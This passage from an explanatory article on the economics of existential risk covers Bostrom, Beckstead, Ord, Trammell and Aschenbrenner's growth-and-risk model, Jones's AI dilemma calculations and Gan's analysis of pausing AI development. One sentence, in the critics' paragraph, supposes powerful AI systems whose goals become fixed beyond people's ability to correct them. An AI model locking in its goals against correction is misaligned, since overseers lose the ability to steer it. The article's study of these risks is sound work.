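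Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million.

This depends heavily on *δ*. With a constant *δ* of 1 percent a year, the same percentage point would be worth a delay of only about one year. It also depends on the total view, or something close to it. For someone who cares only about people already alive, Bostrom calculated, extinction would mean that six billion people each lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty and disease, but it would not outweigh everything else. Such a person might even want faster progress, in the hope that new medicine would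 arrive in time to help people alive now.

In the 2013 dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead extended the argument to changes short of extinction and distinguished moving faster along a path from changing the path itself. Suppose the world's well-being will rise from 10 to 100 over the next two centuries and then stay at 100 for a million years. Getting there ten years sooner adds ten years at 100 and removes ten at 10, a gain of 900. Raising the final level from 100 to 101 adds about a million.

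The weak point is predicting which actions have effects that last so long. A better school system or constitution may make no difference after 500 years. Extinction is the clearest example of a change that would certainly last, which is one reason it gets so much attention.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers every catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and what Ord calls a "world in chains". *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, describes the latter as a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime's economy might grow for centuries, so its GDP could look excellent throughout.

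Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.18 percent, almost twice Stern's figure. This is an informed guess, since there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a rate. Ord also estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing such risks, roughly a millionth of its GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think the true effort is much larger, because regulations that hold back dangerous products also cost money and many precautions against smaller disasters help with the largest ones.

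### Whether growth can pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing growth is usually not the safer choice, even if growth makes the world more dangerous. They start with the risk that comes from having dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, rather than from inventing it. If technology stopped advancing today, the yearly risk would never go away, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. A dangerous stage with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent carries a total risk of 9.5 percent if the world takes 100 years to pass through it, but 4.9 percent if growth is twice as fast and it takes 50 years.

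This helps only if a safer stage follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth may bring one about, because rich people lose little by giving up some consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. In their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk, but a society can halve the risk by giving up about 30 percent of what it could consume. People give up nothing at first, so the risk rises with growth until they begin to give up more and more, and then it falls. Economists have found a similar rise and fall for some kinds of pollution.

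The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely only if *η*, the same number as in Ramsey's rule, is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, the yearly risks add up without limit, and a catastrophe is eventually certain even if governments respond as well as they can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an *η* of 1.5, in line with common estimates, and assume that today's risk is 0.1 percent a year and rises for roughly another 25 years. The chance of survival is then about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points, even though the model favours growth.

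Their conclusion is less clear if the danger comes from *inventing* things. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, the pace of invention makes no difference to the total risk, and stopping is safest. Speed adds to the risk if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate can still have an upper limit if faster experimentation makes each experiment riskier, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026).

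The argument also assumes that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reverse the result. They add that their argument is not a case against regulation, since growth makes people safer largely by making them willing to accept strict rules. A ban on a profitable but dangerous product would lower GDP at once, even though it made people safer, because GDP does not count the reduction in risk.

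Critics doubt that wealth leads to caution. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that rival states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, were among the richest and most powerful countries when they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if the goals of very powerful AI systems become fixed before people understand the danger, a richer society may no longer be able to buy safety.

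In the draft that began this debate, Aschenbrenner warned that a short stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future. But he also accepted that a catastrophe may be unavoidable, however fast the economy grows, if danger increases quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields less and less.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones asked how much risk a society should accept if AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carried a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He called the risk figures "completely made up" and used them to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

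A society in this model should keep using AI as long as the gain from another year of growth exceeds the expected loss of life. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the society should stop once a year of life is worth 10 / 1 = 10 years' consumption. A year of life is worth six years' consumption today. Under logarithmic utility this value rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold for it to reach 10. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the limit is 10 / 2 = 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start.

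Jones also worked out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate.

| *η* | Years of AI use at 1 percent yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction over those years | Largest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent |
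| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

The last two figures in the first row are for an *η* of 1.01. When *η* is 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, so getting richer adds little. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent at an *η* of 2, and 2.6 percent at 3. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because their benefit has no such ceiling.

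Giving later generations more weight does not always make society more careful in Jones's model. If AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk, towards zero in the limit. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because all later generations live longer too. The figure is this high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

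Jones listed two important omissions from the model. It leaves out the possibility that waiting might allow safety research to reduce the risk first, and it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would think extinction far worse and would accept less risk than the table implies. The paper appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). A blog post that extends it, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, at first had an error in calculating how long to pause AI development. The corrected code, from August 2025, shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

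Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a pause in AI development can achieve. A pause avoids the danger of building stronger systems, but existing ones stay dangerous, so the time is useful mainly if researchers spend it on safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance can fall to 8 percent, but customers lose about 13 percent of the value of its services over five years.

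The probabilities come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research is only about half as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep the monthly risk under the proposed limit of roughly 1 percent without falling more than a year behind. GDP would include the full 13 percent loss to customers but none of the benefit from the lower risk.
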